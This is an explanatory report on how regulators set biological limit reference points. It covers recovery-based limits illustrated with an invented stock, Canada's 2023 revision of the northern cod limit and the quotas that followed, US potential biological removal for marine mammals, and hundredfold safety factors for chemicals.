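An invented stock shows how much the definition of recovery matters. Its generation time is five years, and managers aim for a stock of 100,000 tonnes, their estimate of BMSY. The table gives the spawning stock every three years, in thousands of tonnes.

| Year | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 21 | 24 | 27 | 30 | 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
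| Stock | 110 | 65 | 40 | 70 | 105 | 60 | 25 | 45 | 55 | 40 | 30 | 20 |

One analyst counts a stock as recovered if it doubles within two generations. The stock grew from 25,000 tonnes in year 18 to 55,000 in year 24, so the limit is 25,000 tonnes. Another analyst requires the stock to reach the 100,000-tonne target within two generations. The rebound from 25,000 tonnes fell well short of that, but an earlier one, from 40,000 tonnes in year 6, met the requirement, so the limit is 40,000 tonnes.

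In year 30 the stock is at 30,000 tonnes, a fifth above the first limit and a quarter below the second. Canadian fisheries law requires a rebuilding plan for a major stock below its limit, so the government would have to write one only under the second definition. The first definition has the advantage of not requiring an estimate of BMSY, which managers often lack when they resort to Brecover. But it counts a rebound as a recovery even though the rebound stopped at about half the target and then reversed.

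A manager using Bloss would set the limit at 25,000 tonnes in year 30 and lower it to 20,000 in an update in year 33. The stock would then be exactly at its limit, having fallen by a third in three years.

Both definitions are also based only on recoveries and leave out failures to recover. The stock rebuilt from 40,000 tonnes after year 6 but kept shrinking from the same size after year 27. Heavier fishing might explain the difference, and an analyst should check. If it does not, the record contains one recovery and one failure at the same stock size, and Brecover is based only on the recovery.

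A single recovery from a given population size rules out very little, even if no failure is on record. At the usual 95% confidence level, it is compatible with any chance of recovery above 5%, because a stock with a 5% chance would still recover at the first attempt one time in twenty. Three recoveries in three independent attempts would raise that lower bound to 37%, and raising it to 90% would take 29 out of 29. Few fisheries will ever have such a record, and managers would not want to let stocks fall that low repeatedly to collect it.

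### When conditions change

Like other limits based on past data, Brecover assumes stationarity. Barrett and colleagues warn that the environment may have been favourable and fishing light in the year used to set the limit, and that a stock may not recover from the same size under worse conditions.

The invented stock grew by about 17% a year between years 6 and 12. If 18% of the fish died of natural causes each year during that time, and that share later rose to 33% at every age while reproduction and fishing stayed the same, the stock would shrink by about 4% a year. Starting again from 40,000 tonnes, it would fall to about 32,000 tonnes after six years instead of growing to 105,000. The manager could not foresee this from the old record of stock sizes.

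Recalculating the limit for the new conditions can make it more permissive. If α in the salmon example falls from 4 to 2, SMSY falls from 10,000 spawners to about 4,100, and Sgen falls from about 3,300 to 2,600. The limit falls because the target has fallen, even though each spawner now leaves fewer offspring. At the lower α, the run would have to start with 10,000 spawners to reach the old target of 10,000 in one generation. For ICES stocks, Lordan and colleagues would let analysts recalculate a limit from a shortened record only if doing so does not increase the risk to the stock. Lowering the limit in a period of low productivity would increase that risk.

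Natural mortality may also rise because the stock has become small. Predators that eat 5,000 tonnes of a fish each year take 5% of a stock of 100,000 tonnes but 25% of a stock of 20,000 tonnes. Lordan and colleagues, citing Swain and Benoît (2015), say that natural mortality that rises as a stock declines will almost always produce an *Allee effect*, in which a population's growth rate per individual falls as the population shrinks. Ordinary recruitment curves assume the opposite, that thinning out a stock always helps the survivors multiply. The usual measure, recruits per spawner, can miss the effect because the extra deaths may come after recruitment.

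One of the few estimates of where the effect begins comes from cod off southern Newfoundland. Lordan and colleagues report that Perälä and colleagues (2022) found that the usual benefit of lower density began to weaken when the spawning stock was at 44 to 46% of its highest recorded level, which dates from the late 1950s. People have probably fished this cod since the late 1400s, so even the highest recorded level was below B0. If it was about half of B0, which is only an assumption, the threshold is between 20 and 25% of B0.

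A recovery from a size above such a threshold is weak evidence of what would happen below it. A population below the threshold could still recover, since growth may slow there without stopping, but it would take longer. Marentette and colleagues therefore repeat Canadian advice to set the limit above the threshold rather than at it.

### The length of the record

Adding earlier or later years to a record can only lower Bloss or leave it unchanged. If stock sizes were independent from year to year, discarding the first half of a record would raise the lowest value half of the time. Real stock sizes are not independent, but the starting year still matters. Lordan and colleagues note a growing tendency to shorten records because of concern about changing productivity, for instance for North Sea cod and herring. If the surveys of the invented stock had begun in year 12, they would have missed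 the only recovery that meets the stricter definition, and that definition would give no limit.

Mikael van Deurs and colleagues examined this problem in *Biomass limit reference points are sensitive to estimation method, time-series length and stock development* (2021). They used simulated data with a known true limit and records of 51 small pelagic fish stocks. In a summary for Albertsen and colleagues, van Deurs reports that limits based on the smallest stock size with large recruitment usually fell as the record grew longer, although this depended on whether the stock was growing or declining. The limits probably fell because each extra year gives a small stock another chance to produce a good year class by luck. These limits had narrow confidence intervals but deviated from the true value in the simulations, so an analyst could be too confident in them.

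The breakpoint method was less biased and more precise, whatever the length of the record, when recruitment followed stock size closely. Recruitment often varies too much for that, in which case van Deurs suggests also considering other methods. For herring west of Scotland, the smallest stock with above-median recruitment was 46,600 tonnes. The smallest with recruitment in the top fifth was 107,000 tonnes, and the breakpoint was at 430,770 tonnes, close to the largest stock on record. The highest of these candidate limits is more than nine times the lowest, although all three use the same data. Van Deurs proposes resampling the record many times to show how uncertain each limit is, which would at least let managers see the spread.

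### Limits below a tenth of the unfished stock

Albertsen and colleagues compared the limits of 69 ICES stocks with estimates of their unfished size (B0). Half of the limits were below 10% of B0, and the range was 1.3% to 38%. The true proportions may be lower. To estimate B0, they assumed that recruitment stops rising once the stock passes a certain size, which usually gives a smaller B0 than other recruitment curves do.

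The 69 limits come from several methods, so the comparison does not show how many of the low values are due to Bloss. Albertsen and colleagues nevertheless want ICES to stop using Bloss for most stocks, because it reflects how heavily people have fished a stock and has no biological basis. For example, two biologically identical stocks might each have a B0 of 100,000 tonnes. If light fishing never took one below 60,000 tonnes and heavy fishing reduced the other to 8,000, Bloss would set the limit at 60,000 tonnes for the first and 8,000 for the second. Brecover would not solve the problem. The lightly fished stock has no recovery from a low size to observe, and the depleted one might have rebounded once from 8,000 tonnes in good years, which would again put its limit at 8,000.

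A very low limit also weakens other safeguards. ICES caps the fishing rate so that the long-run chance of the stock falling below its limit is no more than 5%. If the limit is close to zero, even heavy fishing meets that condition. In a review of 69 stocks, the cap made no difference for 55% of them.

Albertsen and colleagues also simulated 68 stocks to test different rules when the assumed recruitment curve was wrong. The ICES rule gave the lowest long-term yields and the highest risk of falling below the limits. It did notably better for stocks where the cap reduced the fishing rate, most of which had limits above 10% of B0. This suggests that higher limits would help, but the simulations used a Beverton–Holt curve for every stock, whereas ICES experts choose a curve for each one. Participants at the follow-up workshop objected to this use of a single curve type and asked for further work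 before ICES adopted the conclusions.

### Floors and cross-checks

Requiring every limit to be at least a set share of the unfished stock size (B0) would rule out the lowest of these limits. Albertsen and colleagues propose that ICES set the limit at a clear breakpoint where the data show one, and otherwise between 10 and 25% of B0, depending on the biology of the stock. They would keep the lowest stock size that produced a good year class as the limit only for stocks with occasional large year classes. New Zealand already has a floor of 10% of B0, below which managers consider closing the fishery.

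Suppose the invented stock's target of 100,000 tonnes is 40% of B0, so B0 is 250,000 tonnes. A 10% floor is 25,000 tonnes, the same as the more lenient version of Brecover, so it changes neither version. A 20% floor, like Australia's, is 50,000 tonnes, which is higher than both versions and overrides them.

Floors depend on B0, which is especially hard to estimate for stocks with a long history of fishing, such as North Sea cod. Lordan and colleagues report that 10% of B0 was unrelated to the limits that analysts had derived in other ways. For some stocks it was well above sizes at which recruitment had apparently been high, so a floor there could close a fishery that was doing no damage. For others, 10% of B0 may be too low. Rindorf and colleagues (2022), whose results Lordan and colleagues include, estimated that only 32% of stocks still produced three-quarters of their maximum recruitment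 at 20% of their largest recorded size. That size may be closer to 10% of B0, since the largest recorded size was often well below B0.

The 2022 follow-up workshop reached no consensus on replacing the ICES guidelines. It recommended allowing a share of B0 as the limit where the assessment model estimates the recruitment curve itself, as ICES already does for spurdog, a small shark. ICES's *Workshop on the Calculation and Evaluation of New Reference Points* (2024) tried the proposals on more than 20 stocks. Its participants recommended replacing Bloss with another empirical limit for stocks that vary widely in size but show no recruitment pattern. They also wanted analysts to express every limit as a percentage of B0 as a check, and to consider a percentage from the literature or related species if the result looks unreasonable.

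Barrett and colleagues likewise advise comparing several candidate limits. Managers can have some confidence in the choice when the candidates agree, and can use any disagreement to see where the risks are. Canada's default of 40% of BMSY would give the invented stock a limit of 40,000 tonnes, which matches the limit from the stricter definition of recovery. A floor of 20% of B0 would be 50,000 tonnes. A manager would therefore have good reason to reject 25,000 tonnes, which rests on one partial rebound. The comparison can also suggest that a limit is too strict. If the stock had rebuilt to its target several times from 25,000 tonnes, under conditions like today's, the manager would have reason to doubt the estimate of B0 behind the 50,000-tonne floor.

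## Northern cod, 2010 to 2026: revising the limit

Northern cod, the Atlantic cod stock off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland, left Canada's most serious danger category in 2023 because scientists lowered the limit. Fleets caught 810,000 tonnes in 1968. The stock then declined, partly recovered in the 1980s, and shrank by more than 90% in the early 1990s. Canada closed the main commercial fishery in 1992 and reopened it in 2024.

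Fisheries and Oceans Canada's national policy of 2009, *A fishery decision-making framework incorporating the precautionary approach*, sorts stocks into three zones. A stock below its limit is in the Critical Zone, where managers must keep catches as low as possible. A stock between the limit and an upper boundary is in the Cautious Zone, where managers weigh the state of the stock against the needs of the industry. A stock above the upper boundary is in the Healthy Zone, where social and economic considerations come first. Under the policy, scientists set the limit on biological grounds, and managers set the upper boundary after consulting the industry and others. Moving either boundary changes how much fishing the policy allows, even if the number of fish stays the same.

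### The average of the 1980s

From 2010 the limit was the average spawning stock of the 1980s, the last time the stock had produced medium numbers of young fish, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024). Scientists could calculate this historical proxy from the stock's record without knowing BMSY.

The assessment model adopted in 2016 gave little basis for replacing this limit, because its data started only in 1983. They covered the end of a partial recovery and then the collapse, but not the much larger catches of the 1960s or the decline that followed. The model let recruitment drift from year to year, with a break in 1992, and did not link it to the number of spawners. Its developers regarded this as provisional until they had enough data to fit a recruitment curve. Without that curve, the model could not estimate BMSY. A peer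 review examined the limit in January 2019, and the limit still applied in the 2021 assessment, which put the stock at 52% of it.

### Four candidates in October 2023

In October 2023 a review meeting accepted a model that covered the years back to 1954. Government scientists had added landings since 1954, the ages of caught fish since 1962, and data from tagging campaigns in the 1950s and 1960s. They had also added surveys of cod in their first two years of life and an index of capelin, a small fish that cod eat.

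The longer record covered years with many spawners and years with few, so the scientists could now estimate a recruitment curve. They tried a straight line, a Beverton–Holt curve, and an S-shaped version of that curve that allows for an Allee effect. The data supported the two Beverton–Holt curves better than the line, and showed little sign of the Allee effect that other researchers had found in cod off southern Newfoundland. The meeting accepted the standard Beverton–Holt curve and the estimate of BMSY that came with it.

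The meeting then considered four possible limits. Two were historical averages of the spawning stock, one for the 1970s and one for the 1980s. The participants found these useful for comparison but thought that, with so much data available, the limit should be derived from the stock's recruitment curve. The third was the stock size that produces half of the maximum recruitment on the fitted curve. It resembled the old limit, since both concern the point at which a stock stops producing enough young. The fourth was 40% of BMSY, Canada's default.

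The participants chose 40% of BMSY because it accounts for more of the biology than the half-recruitment limit, which depends only on how many young the spawners produce. BMSY also depends on how many of those young survive to spawn, how heavy they grow and at what ages the fleet catches them. The choice also agreed with national policy.

A limit that accounts for more biological processes is also sensitive to changes in more of them. In the earlier salmon example, halving α cut SMSY by more than half, which would lower a limit of 40% of SMSY by the same proportion. The half-recruitment limit would stay at 10,000 spawners.

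Death rates and fishing patterns had varied greatly since 1954, so the participants also had to decide which years to average when calculating BMSY. They used the whole series, following the 2009 policy. That policy lets scientists restrict themselves to a period of low productivity only if nobody expects better conditions to return.

### The same cod against two limits

Each assessment gives the size of the spawning stock and its ratio to the limit. Dividing the size by the ratio gives the limit in tonnes. The 2026 figures come from Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026).

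| Assessment | Basis of the limit | Spawning stock (thousand tonnes) | Ratio to limit | Implied limit (thousand tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, older model | Average of the 1980s | 411 in 2021 | 0.52 | 790 |
| October 2023, extended model | 40% of BMSY | 368 in 2021 | 1.16 | 317 |
| March 2026, extended model without recent tagging data | 40% of BMSY | 542 in 2026 | 2.28 | 238 |

The first two rows both describe the stock in 2021. The new model's estimate of the stock was about a tenth lower than the old model's, a small difference given the uncertainty in both, but the limit fell by 60%. If the scientists had kept the old limit and changed only the model, the ratio of stock to limit would have fallen from 0.52 to about 0.47. Fisheries and Oceans Canada said that the stock's status had changed because the limit was lower, not because the new model's estimate was higher. It estimated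 a 29% chance that the stock was still below the new limit.

Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2024* (2024) later described the old limit as "roughly 40% higher" than the new one, but by the figures in the table, it was about 150% higher. A limit 40% above the new limit of 317,000 tonnes would be about 444,000 tonnes, and the older model's estimate of the 2021 stock would have been 93% of that instead of 52%. The new limit is about 40% of the old one, so the sentence may have the comparison backwards.

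If 317,000 tonnes is 40% of BMSY, BMSY is about 793,000 tonnes, almost exactly the old limit. This is a good argument for the revision because, by the new model's estimate, the old rule would have kept the stock in the Critical Zone until it reached the size that gives the highest sustainable yield. That size is normally a target, and Canada's default limit is less than half of it.

### From the new limit to a quota of 59,000 tonnes

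Canada lifted the moratorium in 2024, after the revised limit moved the stock out of the Critical Zone. Small inshore fisheries had continued in most years of the moratorium, and the reported catch in 2023 was about 13,000 tonnes. For the 2024–25 season the government authorised total removals of 21,317 tonnes, including commercial, recreational and other catches. It doubled this to 42,867 tonnes for 2025–26.

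In October 2023 the stock still had no boundary between the Cautious and Healthy Zones. Managers set one at 80% of BMSY in early September 2025, according to a critical statement by the conservation group Oceans North, *New DFO definitions don’t mean Northern cod population is healthy* (2025). (DFO is the fisheries department.) The new boundary put the stock in the Healthy Zone, but Oceans North pointed out that the boundary was 270,000 tonnes below the old limit. If the old limit was 790,000 tonnes, the boundary was about 520,000 tonnes and BMSY about 650,000. The limit would then already have fallen from 317,000 to about 260,000 tonnes.

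The commercial quota for 2026–27 is 59,000 tonnes, and 70% of it goes to inshore boats under 65 feet, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *2026-27 2J3KL Northern cod fishery management approach*. The government also extended recreational fishing to seven days a week. Oceans North (2026) expects the two changes together to raise total removals by about 55%, which would bring them to roughly 66,000 tonnes. The group had asked the government to hold removals at 42,867 tonnes.

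The 2026 assessment projected the stock under several levels of catch, and 64,301 tonnes a year is the closest to what Oceans North expects.

| Yearly removals | Chance that the stock is smaller in 2029 than in 2026 | Chance of being in the Healthy Zone in 2029 | Chance of being in the Critical Zone in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 79% | 1% |
| 42,867 tonnes | 36% | 68% | 3% |
| 64,301 tonnes | 44% | 60% | 5% |
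| 85,734 tonnes | 53% | 53% | 8% |

The second and third columns of percentages, unlike the first, depend on where the boundaries are. They look reassuring partly because the boundaries have been lowered.

### How the limit kept falling

Between 2023 and 2026 the limit fell by another quarter, from 317,000 to 238,000 tonnes, although it was still defined as 40% of BMSY, which the model recalculates at each assessment. Marentette and colleagues note that analysts often update model-based limits this way when they add data. The old limit was also model-based, but it was an average of estimated stock sizes, so it would have tended to rise or fall with those estimates.

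Fisheries and Oceans Canada warns in the 2026 assessment that systematic changes in some of the inputs to BMSY, which include death rates and the weight of fish at each age, have lowered it and both boundaries. As a result, the stock's apparent status has tended to improve from one assessment to the next by more than the change in biomass alone would support. For example, cod have become lighter for their age since 2015, which does not justify being less cautious.

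The 2026 stock of 542,000 tonnes falls in a different zone depending on which boundaries managers use:

| Boundaries | Limit (thousand tonnes) | 80% of BMSY (thousand tonnes) | Zone in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 1980s | 790 | none set | Critical, at 69% of the limit |
| BMSY as estimated in 2023 | 317 | 634 | Cautious |
| BMSY as estimated in 2026 | 238 | 475 | Healthy |

The comparison is rough because the 2026 model would also give somewhat different values for the older boundaries. But the current stock is far below the 790,000 tonnes in the first row. Even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for 2026 is only 696,000 tonnes.

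### Growth in 2025 and 2026

The stock has also grown. The 2026 assessment re-estimates earlier years with the same model and limit, so a change in the limit cannot explain the trend in this table.

| Year | Spawning stock (thousand tonnes) | Ratio to limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 284 | 1.20 |
| 2023 | 291 | 1.22 |
| 2024 | 338 | 1.42 |
| 2025 | 449 | 1.89 |
| 2026 | 542 | 2.28 |

The stock nearly doubled from 2022 to 2026, and the confidence intervals for those two years do not overlap. Most of the increase came after 2024. Surplus production was close to zero from 2017 to 2024 and turned positive in 2025. Natural mortality has declined since 2020, and capelin were close to their highest level since they collapsed in 1991.

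How much the stock has grown depends on which assessments one compares. The 2023 review estimated the 2021 stock at 368,000 tonnes. From that estimate to 2026, the headline biomass figure rose by 47% and the ratio to the limit rose by 97%. Within the 2026 model, both rise by about 90% from 2022. This biomass increase is larger because the 2026 model estimates a smaller stock for the early 2020s than the 2023 review did.

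The lower estimates for those years are not settled. Tag returns have not risen with the larger catches, which suggests that the fleet is taking a smaller share of the stock than the catch and survey data imply. Because of this conflict, the model's stock estimates changed repeatedly as new data arrived. They became stable after analysts removed the tagging data from 2020 onwards. The analysts describe this as an interim measure, because they do not know why the returns are low. Fishers may be reporting fewer tags, or cod may be increasing in the north, where the tagging programme has limited coverage. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Science Advice on Guidance for Limit Reference Points* (2023), repeated revisions in one direction are a sign of an error in the model, and removing one of two conflicting data sources does not show which was right. The 2025 survey was also incomplete,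 and the model does not account for the extra uncertainty. The growth is probably real, but its size is less certain than the table suggests.

### Better data or moved goalposts

Government scientists can defend the 2023 revision on several grounds. They had added almost 30 years to the record and could estimate a recruitment curve for the first time. The 40% figure came from a policy published in 2009, long before anyone knew what limit it would give for northern cod, so the scientists had less room to choose a percentage to get the limit they wanted. People from outside the government, including representatives of the fish harvesters' union and Oceans North, also took part in the review.

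The union, FFAW-Unifor, welcomed the 2026 assessment in *Northern Cod Assessment Shows Stock in Healthy Zone* (2026). Its president, Dwan Street, said that harvesters had reported strong signs of rebuilding for years and that the science should reflect what they see on the water. One fleet representative described landing over 60,000 pounds of cod in three days. Such reports fit the growth in the assessment, but they are weak evidence of the size of the whole stock, because boats go where the fish are, and catch rates there can stay high while a stock shrinks elsewhere. In the statement, the union did not discuss where the limit should be.

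In September 2025, Oceans North accused the department of "lowering the goal posts". It said that the stock had shown few if any signs of growth since 2017, that capelin would probably decline, and that calling the fishery healthy could mislead retailers and consumers. The 2026 assessment made the first two claims out of date, and Oceans North accepted in June 2026 that the stock was rebuilding. Its objection to the change of definition does not depend on those two claims, because a stock can grow quickly and still be below the size that scientists treated as the threshold for serious harm until 2023.

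The group's fisheries director, Katie Schleit, also spoke of pressure to deliver good news and of "political convenience". The statement contained no evidence that such pressure had influenced the scientists who set the limit. Managers, however, set the upper boundary, and the policy allows them to consider economic interests when they do so.

### What Canadian guidance says about changing a limit

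The 2009 policy suggests evaluating the whole framework for a fishery after perhaps six to ten years of experience, or sooner if important new information appears. By 2023 the cod limit was 13 years old. Fisheries and Oceans Canada also advises scientists to reconsider a limit when they adopt a new assessment model. NAFO, the international body for the north-west Atlantic, has similar conditions for reconsidering one: a substantial change in information about productivity, evidence of a lasting shift in productivity, or a demonstration that management works better with re-evaluated reference points. The timing of the 2023 review fits all of this guidance, since the new model provided much more information about productivity.

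The guidance is less clear about the choice of 40% of BMSY. It recommends this default when analysts can calculate it and have neither a stock-specific limit nor other grounds for a different choice. Northern cod already had its own limit, and the half-recruitment candidate would have preserved the reasoning behind it. The guidance therefore allowed the switch to the default but did not require it. According to the guidance, 40% of BMSY can also be too low to protect a stock's resilience.

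When a stock's status changes, the guidance asks scientists to explain whether the fish or the method changed, and the 2023 review did so clearly. Marentette and colleagues also advise separating the effect of new information from that of other changes, such as a new model. For northern cod, the extended model's estimates from 1980 onwards were almost the same as before, so the 1980s average, recalculated with the new model, would still be close to 790,000 tonnes. The new data lowered the limit only indirectly, by allowing scientists to calculate a different kind of limit that turned out to be much lower.

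### Evidence and convenience

A regulator may revise a limit on evidence, because it has learned something about where serious harm begins, or for convenience, because the old limit has become too burdensome even though the regulator's view of the harm has not changed. Both kinds of revision can follow new data and produce the same number, so an outsider has to look at how the regulator reached its decision to tell them apart.

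One useful test of a revision is whether the regulator would have accepted the same reasoning if it had raised the limit. Canadian scientists have accepted such results elsewhere. Marentette and colleagues report that changes to the indicators or limit for cod off southern Newfoundland moved that stock from the Cautious Zone to the Critical Zone. Another test is whether the rule for choosing the new limit existed beforehand, as the 40% default did. By these tests, the 2023 revision looks mainly like a response to evidence. Its weak point is the link between the new limit and harm. The new recruitment curve showed no clear stock size below which recruitment became impaired, which undermines the old limit but does not establish that harm begins at 317,000 tonnes.

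Managers may consider economic factors when they set the upper boundary, but it must be far enough above the limit for them to notice a decline and act in time. The 2025 boundary, at 80% of BMSY, is twice the limit, so the stock would have to halve to fall from one to the other. That gap may be wide enough in ordinary years. In the early 1990s, however, estimated natural mortality peaked at a rate that kills about 92% of adult fish in a year, though some of those deaths may have been unreported catches. A decline that fast would take the stock through the whole Cautious Zone between one annual assessment and the next.

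The limit fell from 317,000 to 238,000 tonnes because estimates of productivity changed, not because anyone chose to lower it. But lower productivity is a poor reason to tolerate a smaller stock. Marentette and colleagues describe a common way to prevent such drift, which is to fix the limit for several years and then update it at a scheduled review. However, if a revised model lowers its estimates for every year, a limit fixed in tonnes becomes stricter than intended. Scientists could avoid that by recalculating the old limit with the new model and publishing the stock's status against both the old and new limits. If the boundaries had stayed at their 2023 values, northern cod would have begun 2026 in the Cautious Zone and would have needed to grow by another 17% to leave it.

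## Safety factors for marine mammals and chemicals

The limit for northern cod moved each time scientists re-estimated BMSY. Regulators can avoid estimating an optimum by starting from something easier to measure, such as a count of animals or the result of a feeding trial, and reducing it by a safety factor for each gap in their knowledge. The United States uses this approach to limit human-caused deaths of whales, dolphins and seals, and food and pesticide agencies use it to set safe doses of chemicals. A biologist chose the marine mammal factors by adjusting them in simulations until the limit met a written goal. The chemical factors are round numbers that toxicologists first proposed in 1954 and later checked against data.

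### Potential biological removal

Nets, ropes and ships kill marine mammals by accident. In 1994 Congress amended the Marine Mammal Protection Act to require a limit for each stock, called the *potential biological removal* (PBR). It is the largest number of animals that people may remove each year while the stock still reaches or stays at its *optimum sustainable population*, which lies between its most productive size and the size it would have without human-caused deaths. The formula has three terms:

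PBR = Nmin × ½Rmax × Fr

Nmin is a cautious estimate of the number of animals. Bettridge (2023), in *Guidelines for Preparing Stock Assessment Reports*, defines it as the 20th percentile of the distribution around the survey estimate. If N is the estimate and CV is its standard error as a fraction of N, then

Nmin = N / exp(0.842 × √ln(1 + CV²))

Surveys of harbour porpoises in Monterey Bay in 1997–99 gave an estimate of 1,603 animals with a CV of 0.42. Nmin was 29% lower, at 1,142.

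Rmax is the yearly growth rate of a small population. The default is 4% for cetaceans (whales, dolphins and porpoises) and manatees, and 12% for sea otters and pinnipeds (seals and sea lions). Both values are near the low end of what biologists have measured or calculated. The Schaefer model gives a simple reason for halving the rate, since removing Rmax/2 of the population each year holds it at its most productive size.

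Fr is the *recovery factor*, which by law must be between 0.1 and 1. The default is 0.1 for endangered species and 0.5 for stocks that are threatened, depleted or of unknown status. Analysts lower it if more than half of the animals killed are female, or if the estimate of deaths is very imprecise. They may raise it for a stock that is known to be growing, but Bettridge reserves a factor of 1 for cases where all the estimates are unbiased and the stock's boundaries are certain.

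The North Atlantic right whale is endangered. For the 2026 stock assessment, government scientists estimated that 384 were alive at the start of 2024, with a 95% interval of 375 to 394. The 20th percentile is about 380, so with the default values

PBR = 380 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.76

People may therefore kill or seriously injure about three right whales every four years. In its 2004 rule *Marine mammals*, the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) added a second threshold at 10% of PBR, below which it treats deaths as insignificant. For right whales, that is one death every 13 years.

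The service maintains assessments for 261 stocks, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Marine Mammal Stock Assessment Reports*. NMFS's *Final 2024 Marine Mammal Stock Assessment Reports* (2026), published in April, contains the latest final revisions, which cover 21 of them.

### How Wade tuned the factors

The 1994 law specified the formula but left open the percentile for Nmin and most of the recovery factors. Wade (1994), in *Managing Populations Under the Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1994*, began with two goals. A population should have a 95% chance of being at or above its most productive size after 100 years of deaths at the limit, and a population that starts at that size should have a 95% chance of still being there after 20 years.

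Wade then simulated populations with a capacity of 10,000 animals. Each year the population grew according to

N + N × Rmax × (1 − (N/K)^2.345)

With this exponent, the population is most productive at about 60% of K, compared with 50% in the Schaefer model. Every four years, a simulated survey estimated the population's size with random error, and the PBR formula converted the estimate into a limit. The number of deaths each year varied randomly around the limit. Wade ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of conditions, with the population starting at 30% or 60% of K and the surveys having a CV of 0.2 or 0.8.

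Wade first set the recovery factor to 1 and looked for the highest percentile that met the goal when the data had no hidden faults. With precise surveys, the 50th percentile was low enough. With imprecise ones, cetaceans needed the 40th percentile and pinnipeds the 20th, so the 20th was used for both. A bad survey harms pinnipeds more because their limit is 6% of the estimated population a year, and an estimate three times too high lets people take 18% of the actual population a year until the next survey. The 20th percentile is much more cautious than the Pacific council's highest P\* of 0.45.

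In the second step, Wade kept the 20th percentile and gave the data faults that managers would not know about:

- Deaths were twice the estimated number.
- Surveys found twice as many animals as existed.
- The assumed growth rate was twice the true one.
- The surveys were much less precise than analysts believed.
- The yearly number of deaths varied four times as much as assumed.
- Surveys took place every eight years instead of every four.

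Wade lowered the recovery factor until populations met or very nearly met the goal in each of these trials. This gave 0.50 for pinnipeds and 0.65 for cetaceans. The final study, published in 1998, recommended 0.5 for both.

For endangered species, the goal was instead that human-caused deaths should lengthen the time to recovery by no more than 10%, again with 95% probability. A factor of 0.15 achieved this in 1994. The default is now 0.1, which limits human-caused deaths to a twentieth of the population's maximum growth.

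This tuning made the rule looser than an earlier proposal. In 1993, Barbara Taylor tested the 2.5th percentile with a recovery factor of 0.5, and nearly all her simulated populations finished well above the most productive size. Wade looked for a rule that would still meet the goal but restrict fisheries less. As under the percentile rule for catches, better surveys give fleets a higher limit. For a dolphin stock of unknown status with an estimated 10,000 animals, reducing the CV from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the limit from 55 to 85 deaths a year.

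According to *Incorporating Uncertainty into Fishery Models*, the International Whaling Commission used the same method to design a catch rule for whaling. In both cases, the designers specified measurable objectives, allowed only data that are easy to collect, and used simulations to define the rule and test which errors it could withstand.

### Outside the simulated world

Wade tested the hidden faults one at a time, but real stocks may have several at once. The next table shows where a population would settle if deaths stayed at the limit, using Wade's growth equation with a survey CV of 0.2 and no random variation.

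| Hidden faults | Recovery factor of 1 | Recovery factor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% of K | 90% of K |
| One twofold error | 45% of K | 79% of K |
| Two twofold errors | Dies out | 45% of K |

A factor of 0.5 exactly cancels one twofold error in the death count, the survey or the growth rate. If observers miss half the deaths and the survey also counts twice as many animals as exist, the population settles well below the goal of 60%. When there are no errors, the factor still halves the permitted deaths for a stock that would have met the goal without it.

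The simulations assume that people obey the limit. *Can we manage marine mammal bycatch effectively in low-data environments?*, which reports later simulations for places with poor data, also draws the number of deaths from a distribution around PBR. Under US law, when deaths exceed PBR, the government convenes fishers, conservationists and scientists to plan how to reduce them, but the fishery does not automatically close. Congress can also intervene. In 2022 it blocked until the end of 2028 new rules on lobster and crab gear meant to protect right whales. Since that decision, entanglement has injured or killed 31 right whales, according to a campaigner quoted in NHPR's *House votes to extend regulatory pause on lobster fishery* (2026). Some of those injuries may not have been serious enough to count towards the limit, but PBR for the same period would be about three.

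The House voted in September 2026 to extend the moratorium by seven years. One lobsterman told NHPR that the vote gave him some reprieve after rulings that had seemed to threaten his livelihood. Later in the year the Senate appeared unlikely to take up the bill, according to WSOC-TV's *Senate appears unlikely to vote on Trump-backed moratorium*. Maine's marine resources department had told the state's senators that it no longer considered the moratorium essential, because federal data on whale deaths had improved.

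The formula also assumes that a depleted stock will grow once people stop killing too many of its members. Bettridge acknowledges that some stocks fail to grow for other reasons, and asks analysts to warn in those cases that keeping deaths below PBR may not be enough. A whale that survives entanglement or noise, but has fewer calves because it is in poor condition, may not appear in the count of deaths. *Gauging allowable harm limits to cumulative, sub-lethal effects of human activities* (Williams, Thomas and colleagues, 2016) therefore tries to set limits for harms that do not kill, using two whale populations as case studies.

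In Wade's model, survey results and human-caused deaths varied at random, but births and natural deaths followed a fixed curve. Chance matters more in a small population, and only about 75 female right whales can still reproduce. Oliver Manlik and co-authors have built a model, SAMSE, that includes such random events. It gives stricter limits than PBR, according to the University of New South Wales news release *How much is too much?* The PBR formula is even harder to use for seabirds. *Application for potential biological removal methods to seabird populations* explains that biologists cannot directly measure a seabird population's total size or maximum growth rate, so they have to approximate both.

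### The hundredfold margin for chemicals

Toxicologists traditionally start from the *no-observed-adverse-effect level* (NOAEL), the highest dose at which they saw no harm in an animal study. They divide it by 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. The result is the acceptable daily intake, the amount a person could consume every day for life without appreciable risk.

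For the sweetener aspartame, the NOAEL in long-term rat studies was 4,000 mg per kilogram of body weight a day. Dividing by 100 gives a daily limit of 40 mg/kg, which the food additives committee of the World Health Organization and the Food and Agriculture Organization reaffirmed in 2023. For a 70 kg adult, that is 2,800 mg a day, the amount in about 9 to 14 cans of diet drink containing 200 to 300 mg each.

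Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed the hundredfold margin for food additives in 1954. They had in mind differences in sensitivity between animals and humans and from person to person, the small number of animals in a study compared with the number of people exposed, and the possibility that several additives might act together. They called the margin a good target but not an absolute measure of safety. Later toxicologists explained it as 10 times 10, with one factor of 10 for each difference in sensitivity, which left no separate allowance for small studies or mixtures.

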